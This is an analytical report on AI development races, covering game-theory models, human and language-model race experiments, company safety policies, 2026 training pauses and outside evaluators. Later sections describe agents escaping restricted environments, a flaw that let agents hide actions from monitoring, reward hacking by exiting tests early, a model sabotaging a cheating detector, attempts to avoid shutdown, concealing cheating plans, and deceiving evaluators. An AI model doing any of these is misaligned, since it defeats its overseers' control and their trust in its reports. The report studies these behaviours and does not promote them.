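The most robust result is that rivals can race even when they would all prefer that everyone slow down. This holds whether the prize is a single victory or a stream of profits, and whether the rivals calculate their best strategy or imitate others. But it holds only for some levels of risk. If the danger is small enough, the rivals are content to race, and if it is large enough and they bear enough of it themselves, some of them slow down without an agreement.

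Risk compensation also appears in these models. In Stafford's draft, states can respond to a safer technology by deploying more powerful versions. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, cutting the hazard above the threshold from 3% to 2% would make lasting joint pacing impossible for the two firms. If they had been pacing, their risk would rise from zero to 2% a period. A faster-moving threshold favours pacing. The effect of safety research therefore depends on whether it lets firms build more without danger or only makes crossing the threshold less deadly.

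The claim that rivalry always raises risk is less robust. It holds for enmity in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Stafford. But in the September model, raising *β* while holding *α* fixed lowers the lower cutoff and leaves the upper one unchanged, even though a rival's progress then hurts a firm more. Firms that harm each other more by advancing have more to gain from slowing down together.

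The result also depends on who suffers from a disaster. With *μ* and *e* at 1 and no information, Armstrong's two teams each choose a safety of 0.5 when a disaster ruins both. If a disaster instead ruins only the team that causes it and leaves the prize to its rival, each team chooses 0.75, and the chance of a disaster falls from 50% to 25%. The teams are more careful because the loser can still get the prize if the winner destroys itself. A shared disaster therefore weakens the incentive to be careful when each team chooses once. But when firms can respond to each other over time, it also gives each firm a reason to slow down if its rival does.

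The models conflict over information mostly because some deal with information about rivals' capabilities and others with information about their actions. In Armstrong's model, the information is about capability and no team can respond to a rival's choice of safety, so learning that a rival is close can only affect how hard a team pushes. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms see what their rivals have done and can match it. An evaluator inside a company might therefore do more good by confirming that the company is keeping to an agreed pace than by publishing exactly how close two companies are.

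Some of the models' shared assumptions are doubtful. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, both firms know the hazard and agree on it. If one firm in the table believes the hazard is 1% and the other believes it is 5%, the first will race and the second can't stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this kind of problem the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious actor may decide the outcome. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on general AI, and several of the projects dismissed safety concerns. Most of the models have two players. *Racing to Ruin*'s limit on how far competition goes also holds for more firms, but only if they immediately see when another stops and know that all of them are rational.

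### Is "race" the right word?

Critics of the word "race" object that it makes a choice look like a necessity. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, isn't even in a country's own interest. They point out that the usual case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and they reply that racing increases several kinds of risk, makes opponents more likely to race too, and may bring smaller benefits than people think.

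The objection to the prisoner's dilemma is strong if the danger is shared and rivals respond to each other. In the middle region of the September model, a firm should race only if it expects its rival to race. *Racing to Ruin* quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic saying in January 2026 that they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did. That preference fits the middle region better than it fits a prisoner's dilemma, but executives can state this preference without holding it. And if firms think the hazard is below the lower cutoff, they will race whether or not the situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

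Another objection is that believing in a race can create one. Han and colleagues warn that, whether or not an AI race is real, people who believe in it may cut corners on safety to win. Fear of a German atomic bomb, for example, helped drive the Manhattan Project, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. In the models, such beliefs matter most where racing and pacing are both equilibria, because each side's expectations then determine which one they reach.

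Armstrong's model has a finish line, and its results depend on how much better it is to come first. In the September model, firms go on earning more as their capability grows, with no finish line, and they can still race until disaster strikes. Someone who doubts that anyone will "win" AI therefore has good reason to doubt Armstrong's numbers, but firms may still have an incentive to stay ahead.

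## How do people and companies behave in AI races?

In experimental games that simulate AI races, players take a risk more often when their rival has just taken one. Two leading AI companies have likewise adopted policies that let them be less careful if their competitors are. But both companies halted some of their work in 2026 after losing control of AI systems.

### An AI race between pairs of people

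Fernández Domingos and Han tested the theory on people in an experiment that they published in July 2026. They paired up participants online, gave each an imaginary company to run, and analysed the decisions of 338 of them. The race works as follows:

1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
2. A Safe choice earns 1 point if the rival is also safe and 0.6 if not. An Unsafe choice earns 2.4 or 2 points.
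3. After the fifth round, and after every later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending.
4. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points. Players who tie share them.
5. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected players' taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

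The payoffs may partly explain why the level of risk mattered so little. These are the expected points for one player in a race of nine rounds, the average length:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Unsafe once, rival always safe** | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| **Always unsafe, rival always safe** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| **Both always unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |

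Choosing Unsafe once is enough to beat a rival who is always safe, and it carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% hardly changes the value of choosing Unsafe once, but it matters much more to someone who always chooses Unsafe. People in the experiment chose Unsafe in more than half of the early rounds.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and the discussion both point this way.)

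### Do people take risks because they are falling behind?

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from exploratory analysis that the researchers carried out after their registered predictions failed.

The clearest pattern is that a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The odds were about 1.8 times as high as when the rival had chosen Safe (a coefficient of 0.607 in the fullest regression).

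If both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was one step behind had odds of choosing Unsafe about a third higher than a player who was level (the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296). This result only just reaches the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.048), and misses it when the regression leaves out the player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). It also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the coefficients add up to +0.170, so being ahead went with slightly more risk-taking. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no clear effect of position.

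The association with the rival's last move is more robust, but it also weakens in the type of regression that the researchers preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. The coefficient falls to 0.282, just short of significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the larger coefficient may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were often unsafe, rather than players responding to their rival's latest move. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these coefficients as causal.

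Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. Testing that would require a comparison group of people who developed the technology without a rival.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tests language models in the same game, comparing 60 players from each of seven models with 340 people. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so the study isn't an independent check on their work.

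Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and ranged from 73% to 83% for three Gemini models.

People vary more, and this difference is larger than the difference in averages. A program that sorted the games by their sequence of moves found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, but every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. Opus 5 also responded far more sharply to danger than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

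A model can also match the human average for different reasons. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, and it was about as important for Claude Sonnet 5. But it was a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano did, even though that model's average was closest to the human one.

Models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often when told that their company's executive liked risk than when told that the executive disliked it. People's measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to how they played, but the two results aren't comparable because nobody told the human players how to behave.

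It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game altered the model's choices when P meant safe, but not when Q did. Moves that look like a strategy may therefore depend heavily on the wording.

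Risk didn't rise steadily with the number of companies in a race. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. The payoffs also changed with the number of companies, so this is a poor test of the claim in Armstrong's model that extra teams usually make a race more dangerous.

### What can these games show about firms?

The games leave out much of what an AI company has to consider. Players see each of their rival's moves immediately, while companies keep much of their work secret. Players also can't talk to each other, and they have no public to harm, no regulator to answer to and no employees who might resign in protest.

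The experiment suggests looking at companies' records to see whether they change their safety practices after a rival does. Written policies are a good place to start, because they can show in advance how a company intends to respond.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which AI capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards they require. A new clause says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

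The clause refers to competition, but there may also be another reason for the clause. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's system, refusing to give it protects fewer people than before. This argument is reasonable for misuse but weaker for AI systems that escape their developers' control, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger from the first.

The clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival is laxer, but doesn't oblige it to tighten them if a rival is stricter. The conditional players in the experiment's evolutionary model, by contrast, also become safe again when their rival does.

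Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to Semafor, it dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition is close to what Fudenberg and Koh's model implies, since a firm that is well ahead gives up less by slowing down.

Competition explains this decision better than it explains the companies' other decisions discussed here, since the new rule refers to competitors directly. But rivals may not be the only reason. A pledge to pause restricts a company little when dangerous systems seem years away, but more as they get closer. Anthropic might have wanted to escape that restriction even if the number and strength of its rivals had stayed the same. Both policies describe what a company would allow itself to do, which isn't evidence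 that it has since released anything with weaker safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported. Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and at the end of August the company wrote that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

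OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training of its most capable models after one of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded, moving between OpenAI's systems and reaching the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

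The incident explains why OpenAI paused and why it resumed once it had made its repairs. Competition can't explain why it stopped, since stopping gave its rivals a chance to gain on it. Pausing didn't require generosity, because much of the danger fell on OpenAI itself, as it does on careless developers in Han's models. An agent loose on the internet can expose the company to lawsuits and embarrassment.

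The September pause was therefore more like closing a factory to mend a machine than like pacing. It didn't depend on any rival slowing down, and it ended without waiting for safety research in general to catch up. An 11-day stop is also a small sacrifice. The pauses show that competition doesn't always force companies to keep going, but they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year.

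Outsiders can't easily tell whether the repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported in October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

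OpenAI has also moved staff towards safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident. This again suggests that the incident was a cause, although the rise had begun earlier. OpenAI was speeding up at the same time. Its median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October, to $2,400.

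### Outside evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic committed to providing this access without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that his company would do the same.

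Both companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could leak trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

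The terms differ considerably. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in Apollo's other statements about its work at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | six people | six people, for four months |
| **Access** | roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | selected models, data and records, chosen for each assessment |
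| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; OpenAI must be told before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| **What the company can withhold** | customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | anything it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
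| **Publication** | no veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how they limit its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

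OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can see the company's internal Slack messages, which employees can read. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners and the planned investigations, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

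Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The magazine recalls that METR staff and another researcher had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand. A longer stay should help with that problem, even on OpenAI's narrower terms.

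Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses too. Gyges argued in September that METR was too small to check Anthropic and too close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. The October terms partly address his criticism, since Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings. But Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose its government supervisors.

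### What drove the evaluator programmes?

Competition is a better explanation for the limits on evaluators' access than for the programmes themselves. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Competition thus makes companies hide some of the information outsiders would need to confirm that the companies were slowing down.

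OpenAI may have had several other reasons for letting evaluators in. Altman's pledge came after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, so concern for OpenAI's image probably played a part. Politics may have played a part too. In September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's announcement presents its programme as support for the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admits political pressure forced it to act, but in the sentence it quotes, OpenAI says only that the assessments support its commitments.

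California sued OpenAI in the same week as the November announcement. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety. Altman had made his pledge two months earlier, so the suit can't have prompted it, though companies often anticipate legal trouble.

Mowshowitz notices that OpenAI's announcement mentions the accord but not Altman's pledge. The accord's promise is vaguer and so easier to keep. A shared minimum standard can improve the practices of the least careful signatories, but it can also give a company that promised more a respectable reason to do less. OpenAI may still expand the programme, so it is too early to say which effect will be larger.

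### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic has long argued that a careful company can improve its whole industry by competing in it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and explained it in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. A company adopts a good practice before it has to. The practice makes the company more attractive, for example to researchers looking for a job, so rivals adopt it too. The company then loses its advantage and has to find a new one, but the industry is better off. One of his examples was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, which Anthropic pursued before it had any commercial use.

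There is some evidence that rivals do follow. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released a similar policy in May 2024. But the British government had asked AI companies to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a reason to write one whether or not Anthropic went first.

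The evaluator programmes are a better test, because Altman explicitly matched Anthropic's commitment on the day Amodei announced it. Anthropic's example very likely affected what Altman promised, even if the Hugging Face attack is why he needed to promise something. Two months later, OpenAI delivered a programme weaker than both his promise and Anthropic's version. This makes sense if companies copy one another to attract staff or reassure the public, because everyone can see whether a company has outside evaluators, but few people will read the rules on whom those evaluators may talk to. Critics did read OpenAI's rules within two days, so publishing the terms may put some pressure on the company to improve them.

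The theory also depends on the leader keeping its standards long enough for others to copy them, even when they put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge is evidence against this. The pledge would have required Anthropic to stop work while rivals continued, whereas CNA describes outside evaluators as something AI companies offer to make development safe without slowing it. The evidence so far supports a race to the top in practices that companies can adopt while they keep training, but gives much less reason to expect companies to follow each other in slowing down.

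## Does selection act on AI systems themselves?

Selection acts on AI systems in the sense that companies and customers keep and copy some and drop others. People do nearly all of the choosing, and researchers disagree about whether this selection could still make AI systems selfish. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that a system rewarded for passing a test or pleasing its users can learn to do so in ways the people rewarding it didn't want.

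### Training, release and markets

An AI model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers then choose which models to release, and customers choose which ones to use. Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection fit these processes to different degrees:

| | Training | Release | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What varies?** | the parameters of one network over time | candidate versions of a model | rival models and the texts they write |
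| **What succeeds?** | changes that improve the score | versions that do well in tests and trials | models that people pay for, texts that people share |
| **How do successes carry over?** | each adjustment starts from the last one | the next version reuses parameters, data or methods | revenue pays for successors, rivals copy, and new models train on text found online |

Ordinary training doesn't meet the conditions, because no network leaves more copies than another. Training keeps a single network and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce the error, a method called gradient descent. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) still compares this process to natural selection, treating the random starting parameters as the variation and gradient descent as the force that strengthens useful patterns, but it also describes that force as highly directed. In this report's terms,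 training is optimisation, and it involves selection only when developers produce many versions or answers and keep the best.

Release and markets do meet the conditions for selection. A company trains more versions of a model than it releases, and builds the next model partly from the last. But the population is small, and engineers can redesign a successor so thoroughly that it inherits little.

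### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues as follows:

1. Competition makes companies and armies hand more decisions to AI systems and check them less, because those that hold back lose to those that don't.
2. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. There will be many of them, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread faster than others.
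3. Selection usually favours selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it.
4. The mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate won't make AI systems cooperate with us.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore be selfish. If they are also more capable than people, people could lose control of the future.

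For the third premise, Hendrycks compares an AI agent that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better for its owner, and other firms will copy it. Deception, influence over people and being hard to switch off could help a system spread in the same way.

For the fourth, he considers the usual explanations of cooperation. Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer in return. Kin selection would lead AI systems to favour each other, because they resemble each other more than they resemble us. (The paper states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round here, but the point still holds.) Group selection doesn't help either if a group of only AI systems outperforms a mixed one.

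Hendrycks uses historical evidence to argue that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger, but its decisions are much harder to explain. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the newer systems are more selfish.

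Hendrycks's argument also relies heavily on a broad definition of selfishness, under which an AI system is selfish if it automates someone's job, even if it has no idea what a human is. By that standard wheat is selfish too, since it spread at the expense of forests and the animals in them, yet nobody expects wheat to resist human control. Showing that AI systems that spread at someone's expense will also seek power and resist being switched off takes a further argument about which traits people will end up copying.

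### The breeders' reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that the conditions are minimal, and that a process can meet them and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. In biology, variations are typically many, small and random, and offspring inherit only from their parents. AI engineers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from rival companies, so lines of descent mix.

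For them, the most important difference is that intelligent agents direct the process. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) explains this with dogs. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies, but breeders have made most of them friendly by refusing to breed from those that bite. On this account, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated because people decide to build each new model, as they did with GPT-5, whereas in the wild GPT-4 would have had to outcompete other models and produce GPT-5 itself.

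Boudry argues that market competition doesn't change this, because customers want safe, obedient products. Airlines compete fiercely, for example, and flying has become much safer. Even hostile governments don't want weapons that turn on their makers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that if people select AI for usefulness, they should expect it to become submissive and sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them. The danger is then that it reinforces people's unrealistic beliefs.

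The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar objection soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he complains that Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80% without a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics both have many. Cowen wants a model in which people, at least at first, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wants it to include contracts that reward an AI system for good results, like those employers use with staff whose work they can't watch.

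Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection could make very capable AI systems dangerous if they ever reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive. Boudry takes this possibility more seriously than he did before reading Hendrycks. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that natural selection is proven to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in living things.

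### Can the breeders see what they are breeding?

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and replied in his paper's appendix that people who choose between AI systems are under competitive pressure too, so they often select whatever keeps them in business. If one developer accepts lower performance to select against selfishness, another may not. By the time a harmful trait becomes obvious, people may also depend on the system too much to withdraw it. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection.

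That goes too far, because a company under pressure still wants a product that obeys it, whereas wild animals don't have to obey anyone. Competition might lead the company to accept an agent that cheats customers, but the company has no reason to want an agent that cheats it.

Hendrycks's stronger reply is that people can only select for what they can detect. A system that behaves well when it is being checked, and otherwise does whatever benefits it, looks the same to its evaluators as an honest one. Dog breeders know which dogs bite, but egg companies that tested hens in individual cages couldn't see which ones would attack their neighbours. The airline example has the same weakness as the dog example, since everyone hears about a plane crash.

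The dispute is therefore mostly about the third premise, particularly whether the people doing the selecting can recognise the traits they want to avoid. Two models published in 2026 support this reading and partly provide what Cowen asked for.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) imagines AI programs that design their own successors. People can't control the probability that a program proposes a given successor, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. That allocation is the program's fitness. Fitness can fall over time because a program that does well may design poor successors. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every program has some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself, the population ends up at the highest fitness it can reach.

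Harris then supposes that deceiving the human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, so evolution in the model favours both ability and deception. In an invented example where people control reproduction throughout, program A has an ability of 10 and never deceives anyone, while program B has an ability of 9 but deceives evaluators into adding 3 points. Both start with equal computing power, which is multiplied each generation in proportion to their scores. After 20 generations, B has 38 times as much as A. If evaluators could score ability alone, A would have eight times as much as B.

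*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of people and a population of AI systems. Helping people slows an AI system's growth, but people can favour the helpful systems, for example by restoring them after a failure. If this support goes to the wrong systems too often, selection favours no alignment at all, even when AI systems depend on people to restore them. For example, suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 10 units, and people can give 50 units of growth to whichever of two systems they think is helpful. The helpful system grows more on average only if people pick it more than 60% of the time.

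Both models are simplified. In Harris's model, programs don't communicate or adapt to what people do. The two models show that human control over reproduction isn't enough by itself, but they can't be used to determine how accurate real evaluators are.

### When training produces a different goal

Misalignment can also arise within training, before anyone decides what to release. The training process is an optimiser, because it searches for parameters that score well on some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how this process may produce a network that is itself an optimiser, searching through possible plans for those that score well on an objective of its own. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Developers don't specify the network's objective. It emerges because it worked during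 training, so it can differ from the objective the network was trained on.

Their example is a program that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward for reaching the door. Every door in training is red, so the program may learn to head either for doors or for red things, and both score the same. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors, a program that learned to head for red things will skilfully reach the wrong target.

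Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, which means rewarding what the developers want, from inner alignment, which means getting the system to pursue what they reward. A flawless reward for reaching doors would solve the outer problem but not the inner one. The worst case is deceptive alignment, in which the system pursues some other goal but scores well because doing so serves that goal.

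In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues observed something like the maze example in a real system. They trained a program on a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned a behaviour that earned the reward in training but often missed it once the coin moved. This doesn't show that the program contained a search process with its own objective.

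### The comparison with human evolution

Hubinger and colleagues compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more surviving descendants, but it produced people who don't generally care how common their genes become. They want things like food, sex and status, which used to lead to descendants. With contraception, they can have sex without children, and many choose to have few or none.

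Hubinger and colleagues write that they don't expect the analogy with evolution to withstand close scrutiny, and offer it mainly as an illustration. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, made the most detailed criticism in 2023. He argued that evolution acts on genes, which specify how a brain learns, and that each person then learns most of what they want during their lifetime. Evolution can't correct what a brain has learned, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network being trained directly, many thousands of times. Pope adds that someone who grows up with ice cream and someone who grew up on the savannah learned from different experiences, so they resemble two models trained on different data rather than one model whose goal failed in new surroundings.

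This weakens the analogy as a forecast. AI developers can also examine a network, change what they reward and start again. But the analogy still shows that selecting for an outcome can produce a system that pursues something else, and the coin experiment shows that direct adjustment doesn't rule this out. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in advanced AI systems.

### Training that rewards cheating on a test

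Developers often train models to write code by rewarding code that passes automatic tests. A model can earn the reward by passing the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that learned to do this. They gave it documents describing some ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made the testing software record a pass.

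Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of cases. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked surprisingly well. It went on cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

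In the same year, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as filling a text with the words a grader was looking for. The model then exploited new tests and sometimes tried to avoid being shut down.

Both studies deliberately used training material that taught cheating, so the results don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. They do show that rewarding a model for a narrow trick can change much more than its use of that trick. They also complicate Harris's suggestion that evaluators could reduce the risk of deception by relying on purely objective criteria, because the coding tests were automatic and the model still passed them by cheating.

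Punishing visible cheating can make cheating harder to detect. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model in training often wrote down its plan to cheat before cheating. When they penalised such plans heavily, the model learned to stop writing them down but kept cheating. This is the kind of selection for concealment that Hendrycks warned about, though it happened inside a training run rather than in a market.

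### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou's "Moloch's Bargain" is the closest experimental test of market pressure, and in it training for sales seemed to increase deceptive marketing. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who chose between them.

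El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the version of each pitch that most of the audience preferred, discarded the other, and trained the model to write more like the winner. The pitches therefore met Lewontin's conditions. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what audience members thought of each version.

They then tested each trained model against its original self on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o judged whether each text was harmful. The table gives the results for misrepresentation in sales and disinformation on social media. A gain of 6.3 points means the trained model won 56.3% of the contests, where 50% would be a tie.

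| Task and model | Training method | Gain in wins (points) | Texts flagged before | Texts flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Llama** | rejection | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| **Sales, Llama** | text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| **Sales, Qwen** | rejection | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| **Sales, Qwen** | text feedback | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | rejection | 5.4 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
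| **Social media, Qwen** | text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| **Social media, Llama** | rejection | 2.8 | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| **Social media, Llama** | text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The headline claim that 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing combines results from two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3% but misrepresentation by only 5.7%. Text feedback produced the 14.0% increase in misrepresentation, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three extra pitches in a thousand. Even that increase is doubtful, because GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times and the whole difference comes from one round. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the original model's pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's.

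For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the vote figure comes from Llama and the other two come from Qwen.

The social media result for Qwen is much stronger. The share of posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, with the same model and method that gained 7.5 points. But Llama's disinformation fell while its posts became more popular, so greater popularity doesn't always require more disinformation.

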